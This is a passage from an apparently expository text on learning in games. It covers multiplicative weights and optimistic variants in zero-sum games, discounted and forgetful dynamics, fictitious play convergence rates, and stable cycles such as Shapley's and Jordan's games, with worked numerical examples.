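Up to a constant, $F$ is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the equilibrium and the players' strategies. It is a convex function of the log-odds, so in the plane of $z_R$ and $z_C$ each loop encloses a convex region. Continuous-time play always moves along the tangent to its loop and turns with it. A discrete round follows the tangent in a straight line for a finite distance, and a tangent to a convex curve never enters the region inside. Every round therefore raises $F$, however small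 the learning rate, unless play is exactly at the equilibrium. To leading order, the increase is

$$\tfrac12\eta^2\big[x(1-x)(4y-2)^2+y(1-y)(2-4x)^2\big].$$

The bracket is the variance of Row's payoff across her actions plus the same variance for Column.

Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by 0.5% per round, or about 37% over a circuit of 63 rounds. Halving the learning rate reduces the growth per circuit to about 17%.

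The spiral slows down further out. $F$ rises by about $\eta$ each time a player's log-odds pass through zero, which happens four times per circuit, and a circuit takes about $4F/\eta$ rounds. $F$ therefore grows by about $\eta^2/F$ per round and reaches roughly $\eta\sqrt{2t}$ after $t$ rounds. After 10,000 rounds at $\eta=0.1$, Row's log-odds swing between about −28 and 28. At the ends of each swing, she shows one side with probability below one in a trillion.

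*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that multiplicative weights moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. If there is no interior equilibrium, the players first give up the actions that no equilibrium uses, and then move away from equilibrium among the remaining actions. The result extends to other regularisers, to networks of zero-sum games, and to players whose learning rates differ or decrease.

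### Stretching and sensitivity to the starting point

In continuous time, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume in the space of score differences. Discrete rounds enlarge it. In Matching Pennies, one round multiplies the area of a small cloud by

$$1+16\,\eta^2\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y),$$

which is 1.01 at the equilibrium and 1.0064 at the starting point above. The expansion arises because both players move at once. If they took turns, each move would only push the cloud askew and its area would stay the same.

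*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) generalises this calculation. The volume grows by a factor of $1+C\eta^2$ plus much smaller terms, where $C$ depends on the current strategies. In a zero-sum game, $C$ is the variance of a certain combination of payoffs, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only in trivial games where both players have a dominant action. If both players always receive the same payoff, $C$ has the opposite sign and the cloud shrinks.

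As long as every action keeps at least some fixed probability, the cloud's volume therefore grows exponentially. But scores change by a bounded amount each round, so the region the cloud can reach grows only polynomially. Some of its points must eventually leave the part of the strategy space where every action has at least that probability. Since the initial cloud can be as small as we like, any starting point has others arbitrarily close to it from which play leaves that part of the space.

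Exponential growth in volume also means that small initial differences grow exponentially. Cheung and Piliouras measure this by the Lyapunov time, the time two nearby paths take to double their distance, and show that it is at most of order $1/\eta^2$ rounds. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies at $\eta=0.1$, the distance doubles in about 140 rounds. They call this chaos, although the scores spread without bound and chaotic motion in the usual sense stays bounded. The stretching also fades in Matching Pennies, because the product in the formula tends to zero as play spirals outwards. By contrast, the chaos that large learning rates cause in congestion games is bounded and does not fade.

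### Smaller steps and time averages

A player can reduce the learning rate over time. If each round's rate multiplies only that round's payoff, the tangent argument still applies, so smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. With rates proportional to $1/t$, the total outward drift is finite and play eventually circles a fixed loop ever more slowly. With rates proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the drift never stops, and Cheung and Piliouras show that play can still get close to the boundary.

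The time averages do better. Column's average probability of heads over $T$ rounds differs from one half by

$$\frac{z_R(T)-z_R(0)}{4\eta T}.$$

After 10,000 rounds in the example, this is at most about 0.007, even though both players spend most rounds close to a pure strategy. In general, a fixed learning rate guarantees only that average regret falls to a level proportional to $\eta$, so the bound ensures exact convergence of the averages only if the rate decreases.

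An average can describe what happens poorly. In an example from Cheung and Piliouras, two parties competing for votes take positions that are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

### How slow averages can be in fictitious play

Fictitious play has no regulariser, but its average strategies also converge in zero-sum games, as Robinson proved in 1951. The duality gap of a pair of strategies is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Robinson's argument shows that when the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the duality gap of the average strategies after $t$ rounds is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. In Matching Pennies this is $1/\sqrt t$, and Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the same rate holds in every zero-sum game.

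In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) prove that no single polynomial rate holds in general. For every integer $k\ge2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks exactly like $t^{-1/k}$. Daskalakis and Pan had found slow examples in 2014, but these relied on adversarial tie-breaking between best responses. In 2025, Wang found a game without such ties where the gap falls like $t^{-1/3}$. The new games have no ties after a prescribed first move, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the construction.

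The construction starts from Rock-Paper-Scissors, with both players always choosing the same action. In the $q$th phase they play each action about $3q$ times in a row, and the highest score rises by one. After $q$ phases, about $4.5q^2$ rounds have passed and the highest score is about $q$. The gap is twice this score divided by the number of rounds, so it falls like $1/\sqrt t$. Each larger game adds actions that become best responses only after a long block of play. Playing them restores the earlier differences between scores at a higher overall level, so the block can repeat. In the $k$th game the highest score grows like $q^{k-1}$ and the number of rounds like $q^k$, so the gap falls like $t^{-1/k}$. With $k=4$ and 20 actions, reducing the gap by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

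### Counting the latest payoff twice

A small change to multiplicative weights turns the outward spiral into an inward one. An optimistic learner treats the latest payoff as a forecast of the next one and adds it to the score a second time before choosing her strategy. The forecast from the previous round drops out when the new one comes in, so her log-odds change by

$$\eta\,(2v_t-v_{t-1}),$$

where $v_t$ is the payoff difference between her two actions in round $t$.

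With the same starting point and learning rate, optimistic players make the same first move as before, to (0.8, 0.470), because they have no earlier payoff to compare with. Heads now earns Row 0.12 less than tails, whereas the two earned the same in the previous round. Row therefore lowers her log-odds by 0.024, instead of the 0.012 for a plain learner. Column's payoff difference has not changed, so she moves as she would without optimism. In this second round, the product rises from 0.0399 to 0.0400, whereas under plain multiplicative weights it would fall to 0.0397. After the third round it is 0.0401.

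The update equals $v_t+(v_t-v_{t-1})$, the current payoff difference extrapolated one round ahead. A plain learner uses the payoffs from the start of each round for the whole round, so they are on average half a round out of date. Extrapolating by half a round would cancel this delay and keep play on its loop to leading order. Extrapolating by a full round overcorrects by half a round, so $F$ falls by about as much per round as it rose without extrapolation. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per round.

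### How fast optimistic play settles

This is last-iterate convergence, in which the current strategies themselves approach equilibrium. In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved it for optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium and a small learning rate. Wei and co-authors later found a geometric rate, meaning that the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round, though the factor depends on the game. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends geometric rates to harmonic games, which include all two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium.

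The factor can be extremely close to one, for reasons that Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, work out. If the equilibrium is unique and interior and the learning rate is small enough, each round reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it by at least $\frac{1}{20}$ and at most $\frac54$ of

$$\eta^2\times(\text{variance of Row's payoff across actions}+\text{the same for Column}).$$

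A player who almost always plays one action has almost no such variance, even if the other action would give a much higher payoff, so progress stalls near the boundary.

Play can come closer to the boundary when the smallest equilibrium probability, $\delta$, is smaller. The divergence weights each action by its equilibrium probability, so if an action has equilibrium probability $\delta$, its probability of being played can fall to about $e^{-\Lambda/\delta}$ before the divergence exceeds a given level $\Lambda$. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks at a rate that depends exponentially on $1/\delta$, and that no better analysis can remove this dependence. For scale, $e^{-1/\delta}$ is about 0.00005 at $\delta=0.1$ and about two in a billion at $\delta=0.05$.

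Whether play gets close to equilibrium also depends on how one measures distance. For any number of rounds $T$, there is a game with two actions per player in which every strategy pair played up to $T$ is far from the equilibrium. But if a game in this class has an interior equilibrium and both players start with equal probabilities on their actions, at least one of the first $T$ pairs has a duality gap of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ or less. Both results can hold because players may have little to gain by deviating even when their probabilities are far from those at equilibrium.

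### A game that exploits long memories

The best pair up to round $T$ can be much better than the pair at round $T$. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the following game. Each entry is the amount Row pays Column, and $\delta$ is a small positive number.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
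| Row plays A | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row plays B | 0 | 1 |

At the equilibrium, Row plays A with probability $1/(1+\delta)$ and Column plays A a little less than half the time. Suppose both players use optimistic multiplicative weights and start with equal probability on each action.

1. Row often plays B at first, so Column shifts towards B. Row then does better with A, and soon plays it almost always.
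2. Column now prefers A, but only by at most $\delta$ per round, so she needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$ to return to an even mixture. Meanwhile A keeps earning Row more than B, and its lead grows to order $1/\delta$.
3. When Column passes the even mixture, B becomes Row's better action. Row has to work off A's lead first, which again takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$. During this time Column keeps moving towards A, and play ends up far from equilibrium.

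The duality gap is therefore still above a fixed constant after about $1/\delta$ rounds. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can guarantee that the gap shrinks. Cai and colleagues prove this for optimistic regularised learning with a small fixed learning rate and the entropy, quadratic, logarithmic-barrier or Tsallis regulariser with $q<1$. They expect the same for decreasing rates, which make players even slower to change course, and their simulations support this.

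Optimistic gradient ascent avoids the problem. It adds the payoffs, multiplied by the learning rate, to the player's current *strategy* rather than to her total score, then projects the result onto the set of mixed strategies. Suppose A has been better than B by 0.1 for 1,000 rounds and then becomes worse by 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.1. A projection learner has a lead of 10 for A and keeps playing A with certainty for another 900 rounds, until the lead is down to 1. Gradient ascent discards any surplus once A has probability one, so the player starts to shift towards B after a single round. For optimistic gradient ascent, earlier work cited by Cai and colleagues proves that the gap falls like $1/\sqrt T$ in every zero-sum game, with a constant that depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs.

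Optimistic multiplicative weights has an advantage in very large games, because its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Gradient ascent has no such guarantee.

### Discounted scores

Another way to forget is to let old payoffs lose weight. With a discount rate $\lambda>0$, the score of action $a$ follows

$$\dot y_a=v_a(x)-\lambda y_a,$$

so a payoff received $s$ units of time ago counts for $e^{-\lambda s}$ of its original value. For logit learners, the same calculation that led to the replicator dynamics now gives

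$$\dot x_a=x_a\Big[v_a(x)-\sum_b x_b v_b(x)-\lambda\Big(\log x_a-\sum_b x_b\log x_b\Big)\Big].$$

As an action becomes rare, $\log x_a$ tends to minus infinity, so the last term eventually outweighs any payoff disadvantage and pushes play away from the boundary. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2015) derives this class of dynamics and shows that in potential games they converge to approximate equilibria of any desired precision.

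In Matching Pennies, discounting turns the loops into inward spirals. The conserved quantity now changes at the rate

$$\dot F=-\lambda\big[z_R\,(x-\tfrac12)+z_C\,(y-\tfrac12)\big].$$

Each product is positive unless that player mixes evenly, because log-odds are positive exactly when heads is more likely than tails. The argument that rules out asymptotically stable mixed equilibria does not apply, because discounting shrinks volumes in the space of score differences.

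In discrete rounds, this pull has to outweigh the outward drift, which it does near the equilibrium if $\eta$ is below about $2\lambda$. With $\eta=\lambda=0.1$, one round from (0.8, 0.5) raises the product from 0.0400 to 0.0402.

A limit of the process must satisfy $\lambda y_a=v_a(x)$ for every action, which means that

$$x_a=\frac{e^{v_a(x)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{v_b(x)/\lambda}}.$$

This is a logit equilibrium, the best-known kind of quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not exclusively. In Matching Pennies it coincides with the Nash equilibrium, because both actions have the same expected payoff when the players mix evenly, but in most games the two equilibria differ. If Column has to pay Row 3 instead of 1 when both show heads, each player shows heads with probability 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium. With $\lambda=1$, discounted logit learners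 settle at heads probabilities of about 0.47 for Row and 0.31 for Column, and with $\lambda=0.1$ at about 0.35 and 0.32.

In general, a player with $n$ actions can gain at most $\lambda\log n$ by deviating from a logit equilibrium, where $\lambda$ is the discount rate. In zero-sum games, the divergence between the players' strategies and this equilibrium falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$ in continuous time, wherever the equilibrium lies. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the logit equilibrium a better approximation to a Nash equilibrium but slows convergence.

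Players can learn in this way from their own payoffs alone. In Boltzmann Q-learning, a player keeps an estimated value for each action and, whenever she plays that action, moves the estimate towards the payoff she receives. She chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{estimate}/\text{temperature})$. If rarely played actions get correspondingly larger updates, the average motion is the discounted process, with $\lambda$ as the temperature. Leslie and Collins (2005) prove in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* that, in two-player zero-sum games, such learning almost surely converges to a logit equilibrium, which they call a Nash distribution.

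Reducing the learning rate can have a similar effect if the rate multiplies the *whole* score, because old payoffs then lose weight too. If the rate is $c/\sqrt t$ with $c<1$, the distance from equilibrium in Matching Pennies falls like $t^{-(1-c^2)/2}$. The discount fades with time, so it leaves no lasting bias. But with $c=0.5$, the total number of rounds must grow more than sixfold to halve the distance.

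### Does fast convergence need forgetting?

Cai and colleagues conclude that fast last-iterate convergence requires learners to forget. The game with the small payment $\delta$ supports this if "fast" means a speed that holds for all games of a given size, but it does not show that learners with long memories fail to converge.

Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proves that optimistic multiplicative weights converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, even one with many equilibria, if the fixed learning rate is small enough and play starts in the interior. The theorem also covers smooth payoffs that are concave in each player's own strategy. Popov proved the corresponding result for optimistic gradient ascent in 1980, and part of his argument carries over. A corrected measure of the distance to equilibrium never increases,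 so the moves shrink to zero. For gradient ascent, vanishing moves mean that play is approaching equilibrium. Under multiplicative weights, moves can also shrink because play is near the boundary, where the probabilities of rare actions change slowly. Orabona proves that play still approaches equilibrium by showing that at any limit point the unused actions cannot have higher payoffs than those in use. The proof gives no rate, and the game of Cai and colleagues shows that no rate can hold uniformly.

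Outside zero-sum games, a long memory can prevent convergence. Anagnostides and colleagues compare the slow convergence in that game with their own smooth optimisation problem, where projection learning never approaches a stationary point.

Forgetting everything is no guarantee of speed either. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics keep no scores. A player shifts probability towards actions that currently earn more than her average payoff:

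$$\dot x_a=e_a-x_a\sum_b e_b,\qquad e_a=\max\Big\{v_a(x)-\sum_b x_b v_b(x),\,0\Big\}.$$

*Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) uses these dynamics to obtain last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games without a regulariser. In continuous time, half the sum of both players' squared gains $e_a$ falls at least as fast as a constant divided by $t^2$.

In Matching Pennies, play circles the equilibrium at about the same speed as under the replicator dynamics, while its distance from the equilibrium falls roughly like $0.6/t$. The inward pull is proportional to the square of this distance, so it almost disappears near the equilibrium. With a fixed step size $\eta$, the outward drift of discrete rounds exceeds the pull there, and play keeps circling at a distance of about $0.3\eta$. Zhang and Stella therefore let the step size fall like $t^{-2/3}$, and the available gains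 then shrink only like $t^{-1/3}$. Optimistic multiplicative weights, which has no forgetting, approaches this equilibrium geometrically.

Forgetting makes learning more robust to changes in the game or the opponent's behaviour. Zhang and Stella test this in a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose payoffs keep changing. Their dynamics stay closer to the moving equilibrium than a replicator process regularised towards a periodically updated reference strategy.

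In a forward-looking variant of multiplicative weights, each player first computes a near-best response to the opponent's current strategy, using a very high learning rate, and then makes a small update against the opponent's *predicted* response. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method converges at a geometric rate in games with a unique equilibrium, again with a factor that depends on the game. In the paper's experiments, it matches or beats optimistic gradient ascent and seems to adapt quickly when payoffs change. However, players lose the no-regret guarantee. It is still unknown whether any rule can achieve a geometric rate that depends only on the number of actions.

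### Learning from less information

Most of these results assume that a player knows what each of her actions would have earned against the opponent's exact mixed strategy. In actual play, she sees at most the action the opponent chose. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that, under multiplicative weights, play still goes to the boundary with probability one when players draw their actions at random.

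Other rules can converge from sampled play, but more slowly. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), players who see only their own payoffs can approach equilibrium no faster than $t^{-1/3}$ on average, or $t^{-1/4}$ if the bound has to hold with high probability. Players who also see the opponent's actions can achieve $t^{-1/2}$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many rounds for players who see the opponent's actions, and 1,000 or 10,000 times as many for those who don't.

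The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics lose accuracy when payoffs are noisy. Even at equilibrium, random errors make some actions look better than average. The rule responds to apparent gains but not to apparent losses, so the errors do not cancel out. Zhang and Stella prove that, in a game with two actions and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, half the sum of a player's squared gains eventually stays below $0.71\sigma$. This bound is weak, since for $\sigma=0.1$ it still allows a player to gain 0.38 by deviating in a game where a win is worth 1.

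## Shapley's and Jordan's games: stable cycles away from equilibrium

In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies of fictitious play converge to equilibrium even when play itself keeps cycling. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a small game, not zero-sum, in which the averages never settle either. One version has these payoffs:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
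| Row plays A | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays B | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Row plays C | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both players earn nothing if they match. If they don't, one earns 2, the most she can get against her opponent's action, while the other earns 1 and could get 2 by switching to the action that neither is using. These switches form a ring:

$$(A,B)\to(A,C)\to(B,C)\to(B,A)\to(C,A)\to(C,B)\to(A,B).$$

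At the only equilibrium, both players mix all three actions equally and earn 1 each.

### Ever longer stays

Suppose two players use fictitious play in continuous time. Row's score for A starts 1 ahead of her other scores, and Column's score for B starts 1 ahead of hers, so play begins at (A, B). While Row plays A, Column's score for C rises by 2 per unit of time and her score for B rises by 1, so C catches up after 1 unit and Column switches to it. By then Row's score for A has risen by 2 and her score for B hasn't changed, so A's lead over B has grown from 1 to 3. Row's score for B gains 1 per unit of time on A while Column plays C, so Row takes 3 units to switch to B.

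| Profile | Payoffs | Next switch | Time spent, first lap | Time spent, second lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | 2, 1 | Column to C | 1 | 344 |
| (A, C) | 1, 2 | Row to B | 3 | 876 |
| (B, C) | 2, 1 | Column to A | 8 | 2,231 |
| (B, A) | 1, 2 | Row to C | 21 | 5,682 |
| (C, A) | 2, 1 | Column to B | 53 | 14,471 |
| (C, B) | 1, 2 | Row to A | 135 | 36,855 |

The stays lengthen because an action that a player has dropped falls behind for three profiles and has to catch up during the fourth. When Column drops C, for example, its score falls behind the leading score at rate 1 for two profiles and at rate 2 for a third. It then gains at rate 1 until Column returns to it. If $T_n$ is the time spent at the $n$th profile, then

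$$T_{n+3}=2T_{n+2}+T_{n+1}+T_n .$$

The ratio of successive stays therefore approaches the solution of $\mu^3=2\mu^2+\mu+1$, which is about 2.547. Each lap takes about 273 times as long as the one before.

Geometric growth keeps the averages from converging. Whenever a run of one profile ends, that run accounts for about $1-1/\mu$, or 61%, of all the time played so far. The share of C in Row's past play keeps swinging between about 2% and 85%. In the space of average strategies, the path approaches a hexagon around the equilibrium, now known as the Shapley polygon.

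### Jordan's three-player game

In 1993 J. S. Jordan found the same kind of cycle in a game with three players and two actions each. The actions can be labeled heads and tails so that player 1 wants to differ from player 3, player 2 from player 1, and player 3 from player 2. Each player wins 1 for differing and loses 1 for matching.

If all three players show the same side, everyone loses. In each of the other six profiles, exactly one player loses. If she switches, she wins, but the next player now matches her and loses. Player 1 switches, then player 2, then player 3, and so on in turn, and after six switches play is back where it started. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses each side with equal probability and earns 0 on average.

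Fictitious play again stays longer at each profile. After player 1 switches, her new action builds up a lead over the old one until player 3 switches, two profiles later. The lead then shrinks at the same speed and disappears within a single profile. Hence

$$T_{n+2}=T_{n+1}+T_n,$$

the rule for the Fibonacci numbers. The ratio of successive stays approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, and each lap takes about 18 times as long as the last. Each player's average probability of heads keeps swinging between about 19% and 81%.

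### Average play follows the best-response dynamics

Regularised learners never switch as abruptly as fictitious players, but in two-player games their averages obey nearly the same law. As with fictitious play, dividing the scores by the elapsed time $t$ turns them into payoffs against the opponent's average strategy, apart from a remainder left by the initial scores. A learner's strategy $x(t)$ therefore maximises

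$$\sum_a x_a\,v_a(\bar x(t))+\frac1t\Big[\sum_a x_a\,y_a(0)-h(x)\Big],$$

where $\bar x(t)$ is the time average of play. By comparing $x(t)$ with an exact best response to the average, we find that $x(t)$ earns at most

$$\frac{(\max h-\min h)+(\max_a y_a(0)-\min_a y_a(0))}{t}$$

less against that average. For a logit learner with three actions and level starting scores, the bound is $\log 3/t$, which is 0.011 at $t=100$. A strategy this good is close to an exact best response, either to the opponent's average strategy or to one very near it.

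The average itself moves towards current play:

$$\frac{d\bar x}{dt}=\frac{x-\bar x}{t},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d\bar x}{d\tau}=x-\bar x\quad\text{with }\tau=\log t .$$

Since $x$ is nearly a best response to $\bar x$, the average $\bar x$ follows the best-response dynamics on this logarithmic time scale, with an error that tends to zero. The time per lap of Shapley's cycle, measured on the same scale, approaches a constant.

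Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat established this link for the replicator dynamics in 2009. The derivation uses no special property of the entropy, so it applies to every regulariser, steep or not. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) shows that the link still holds when players observe their payoffs with random noise.

Because of this link, the limit points of the averages must form an internally chain transitive set of the best-response dynamics. One can travel from any point of such a set to any other along long stretches of best-response paths inside the set, joined by arbitrarily small jumps. If the average converges, the set is a single point, which must be a rest point of the best-response dynamics and therefore a Nash equilibrium. If the best-response dynamics converge to the same equilibrium from every starting point, the averages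 of regularised learning converge to it too. The Shapley polygon is also internally chain transitive, because a best-response path cycles around it forever. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer showed in 1995 that the averages of the replicator dynamics approach this polygon in Shapley's game.

However, many games have several sets of this kind, and the link does not determine which one a given starting point leads to. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) studies this question for a single population playing against itself. Golman and Page had constructed games with three actions in which almost no starting point leads to a particular equilibrium under both the replicator and the best-response dynamics. Castro shows that this cannot happen if the game has an unstable interior equilibrium and replicator paths do not leave a region around the pure equilibrium in which its action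 is the best response. Both dynamics then reach that equilibrium from every starting point in the region.

The argument does not generally work with three or more players, but it does work in Jordan's game, where each player's payoff depends on only one opponent.

### Testing whether a cycle is stable

Stay times can be calculated by hand when a game is as symmetric as Shapley's or Jordan's. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a method for any finite game and any sequence of profiles. They call a cycle stable if fictitious play follows it forever from an open set of starting scores and all those paths tend to the same proportions between scores. The second condition excludes Matching Pennies, where each starting point leads to its own loop.

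The method uses the preference graph, in which each arrow marks a switch by one player that does not lower that player's payoff. Fictitious play can move only along these arrows, because an action can overtake the current one only while it earns more. A repeating sequence of play therefore traces a closed walk in the graph.

Let $w$ be the list of all players' scores. While play stays at profile $p$, the scores grow at constant rates $u(p)$, the payoffs of every action against the others' actions in $p$. Suppose the next player to switch moves from action $s$ to action $s'$ and gains $g$ by doing so. Then $s'$ catches up after time $(w_s-w_{s'})/g$, when the scores have become

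$$w+\frac{w_s-w_{s'}}{g}\,u(p).$$

Every term is linear in $w$, so the new scores equal a matrix times the old ones. Biggar and Papadimitriou call this matrix the arc matrix of the arrow. Multiplying the arc matrices around the cycle gives the Poincaré matrix, which turns the scores at the start of one lap into the scores at the start of the next.

In Jordan's game we can do the same calculation with score leads. Just after a switch, let $a$ be the lead of the losing player's current action over her other one, and $b$ the same lead for the player who will lose next. The third player has just switched, so her lead is zero. During the coming profile the loser's lead shrinks from $a$ to zero while the other two leads grow by $a$. At the next switch, the new values are

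$$\begin{pmatrix}a'\\ b'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\ b\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1.618 and −0.618. Over a lap of six switches, they are raised to the sixth power, giving 17.9 and 0.056. Whatever the starting leads, each lap therefore makes them about 18 times as large and brings them closer to the first eigenvector, in which $a$ is 1.618 times $b$.

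The general test checks for the same pattern. A cycle is stable if the Poincaré matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, real and greater than 1, and scores proportional to its eigenvector follow the cycle, meaning that at every step the intended profile has the highest scores and the time spent there is positive. Conversely, every stable cycle has such an eigenvalue and eigenvector, except that some of the times may be zero. The test runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the cycle. However, nobody knows a fast way to find stable cycles or to decide whether a game has any.

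The eigenvalues also show how a cycle can be stable even though learning preserves volume in the space of score differences. In Jordan's game, each lap of the cycle stretches a set of score differences by a factor of 17.9 in one direction and compresses it by the same factor in the other. The score differences grow without bound, as they do near a strict equilibrium, and only their ratios converge.

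### From fictitious play to the replicator dynamics

Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under fictitious play if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamics, so the same test works for logit learning. Fictitious play and logit learning differ noticeably only when a player's best two scores are close. In Shapley's game, a logit learner takes about 9 units of time to go from 99% on one action to 99% on the next. Later transitions take no longer, but each stay between them is more than twice as long as the one before.

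A gradual switch also changes the opponent's scores by almost the same amount as a sudden one, because the probability that the new action gains before the scores tie makes up for the probability that the old one keeps afterwards. The error vanishes as scores grow, and scores on a stable cycle grow from lap to lap, so the replicator dynamics come ever closer to fictitious play. Conversely, if a cycle is stable under the replicator dynamics, scores along it must grow without bound, because volume preservation prevents a bounded cloud of paths from shrinking onto a single loop. Fictitious play is then again a good approximation.

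Logit learners in Shapley's game never play a pure strategy exactly, but each time they return to one of the six pure profiles, they come closer to it and stay longer. Between visits they move along the edges that join the profiles. Neither their current strategies nor their average strategies converge.

### Why four-step cycles are different

A cycle in the preference graph has at least four steps, because each player who takes part must switch at least twice. A four-step cycle therefore involves two players with two actions each. One example is an army besieging a fortress. Starting from attack and defence, the players gain 3, 1, 2 and 5 from the four switches.

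Suppose the fortress has just begun to defend, and the army's score for attacking is 6 ahead of its score for staying away.

1. The army attacks a defended fortress. Staying away would earn it 3 more, so it withdraws after 2 units of time. Meanwhile the fortress's score for defending builds a lead of $5\times2=10$.
2. The army stays away. Not defending now earns the fortress 1 more, so it takes 10 units to drop its guard. The army's lead for staying away grows to $3\times10=30$.
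3. The fortress is undefended. Attacking earns the army 2 more, so it attacks after 15 units, by which time the fortress's lead for not defending is $1\times15=15$.
4. The army attacks the undefended fortress. Defending earns the fortress 5 more, so it defends after 3 units, and the army's lead for attacking is now $2\times3=6$.

The army's lead is the same as it was at the start, so every lap takes 30 units. Each lap matters less to the averages as time goes on, and they converge. The army attacks for 5 of the 30 units and the fortress defends for 12, which gives the equilibrium probabilities of 1/6 and 2/5.

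The same cancellation occurs for any gains. Each lead builds up during one profile and disappears during the next, so each gain lengthens one stay and shortens another by the same factor. In Jordan's game a lead builds up over two profiles before it shrinks, and in Shapley's game an action falls behind over three profiles, so the delays compound instead of cancelling.

If the two players in a four-step cycle have other actions available, these may interrupt it. Over each lap, the players use the cycle's actions in equilibrium proportions, so another action gains on those actions exactly when it would earn more than the equilibrium payoff. The cycle therefore lasts if and only if its mixed equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the whole game.

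This explains some older results that Biggar and Papadimitriou review. Berger showed that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every two-player game where one player has only two actions. Almost every path in such a game ends at a pure equilibrium or in a four-step cycle. Krishna and Sjöström showed that if fictitious play follows a longer cycle in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, its averages do not converge. Shapley's example therefore needs three actions per player.

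### Cycles with no way out

In both Shapley's and Jordan's games, no arrow of the preference graph leaves the six-step cycle. The only profiles outside it are those where everyone chooses the same action, and no player would switch to one of these. The cycle is therefore a sink equilibrium, which is a set of pure profiles where a path of arrows leads from each profile to every other and no arrow leads out of the set. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single profile.

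Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle attracts nearby play under the replicator dynamics, for any number of players and any payoffs that give the same arrows. Fictitious play cannot leave such a cycle because no arrow leads out of it. If the cycle has more than four steps, the time spent at each profile also grows from lap to lap. Unequal gains make some stays longer and others shorter, but these effects cancel over a lap, leaving the extra deficits that actions build up while unused. Earlier proofs for Jordan's game relied on symmetry or special payoffs. According to Abbadi and colleagues, it is still open whether the theorem extends to regularisers other than the entropy.

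A cycle with arrows leaving it may also be stable, but that depends on the sizes of the payoffs, so one has to compute the eigenvalues.

### Earning more on the cycle than at equilibrium

Players on these cycles do better than they would at equilibrium. In Shapley's game, the two players' payoffs total 3 at every profile on the cycle, compared with 2 at equilibrium. As play stays longer at each profile, each player's average payoff swings between about 1.28 and 1.72, above the equilibrium payoff of 1. In Jordan's game, two players win and one loses at any time, so their payoffs total 1, compared with 0 at equilibrium.

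Kleinberg, Ligett, Piliouras and Tardos proved in 2011 that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. They studied a family of three-player games with the same preference graph as Jordan's, apparently without knowing of his paper, and showed that the replicator dynamics converge to the six-step cycle.

Changing the payoffs in Jordan's game shows how the gap arises. Suppose a player who succeeds earns $M$ if she shows tails and 1 if she shows heads, and a player who fails earns nothing. Each player is indifferent if the opponent she watches shows heads with probability $1/(M+1)$. At equilibrium she therefore earns $M/(M+1)$, and the three players earn less than 3 in total, however large $M$ is. On the cycle, two players always succeed, one showing heads and the other tails, so the total is $M+1$. With $M=100$, the players earn 101 in total on the cycle and 2.97 at equilibrium.

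### Sink equilibria as predictions

Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed in 2019 that the meaning of a game should be the outcomes of learning rather than its Nash equilibria, and suggested that sink equilibria approximate those outcomes. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. A computer can find sink equilibria from the payoff table in nearly linear time, whereas no efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in general.

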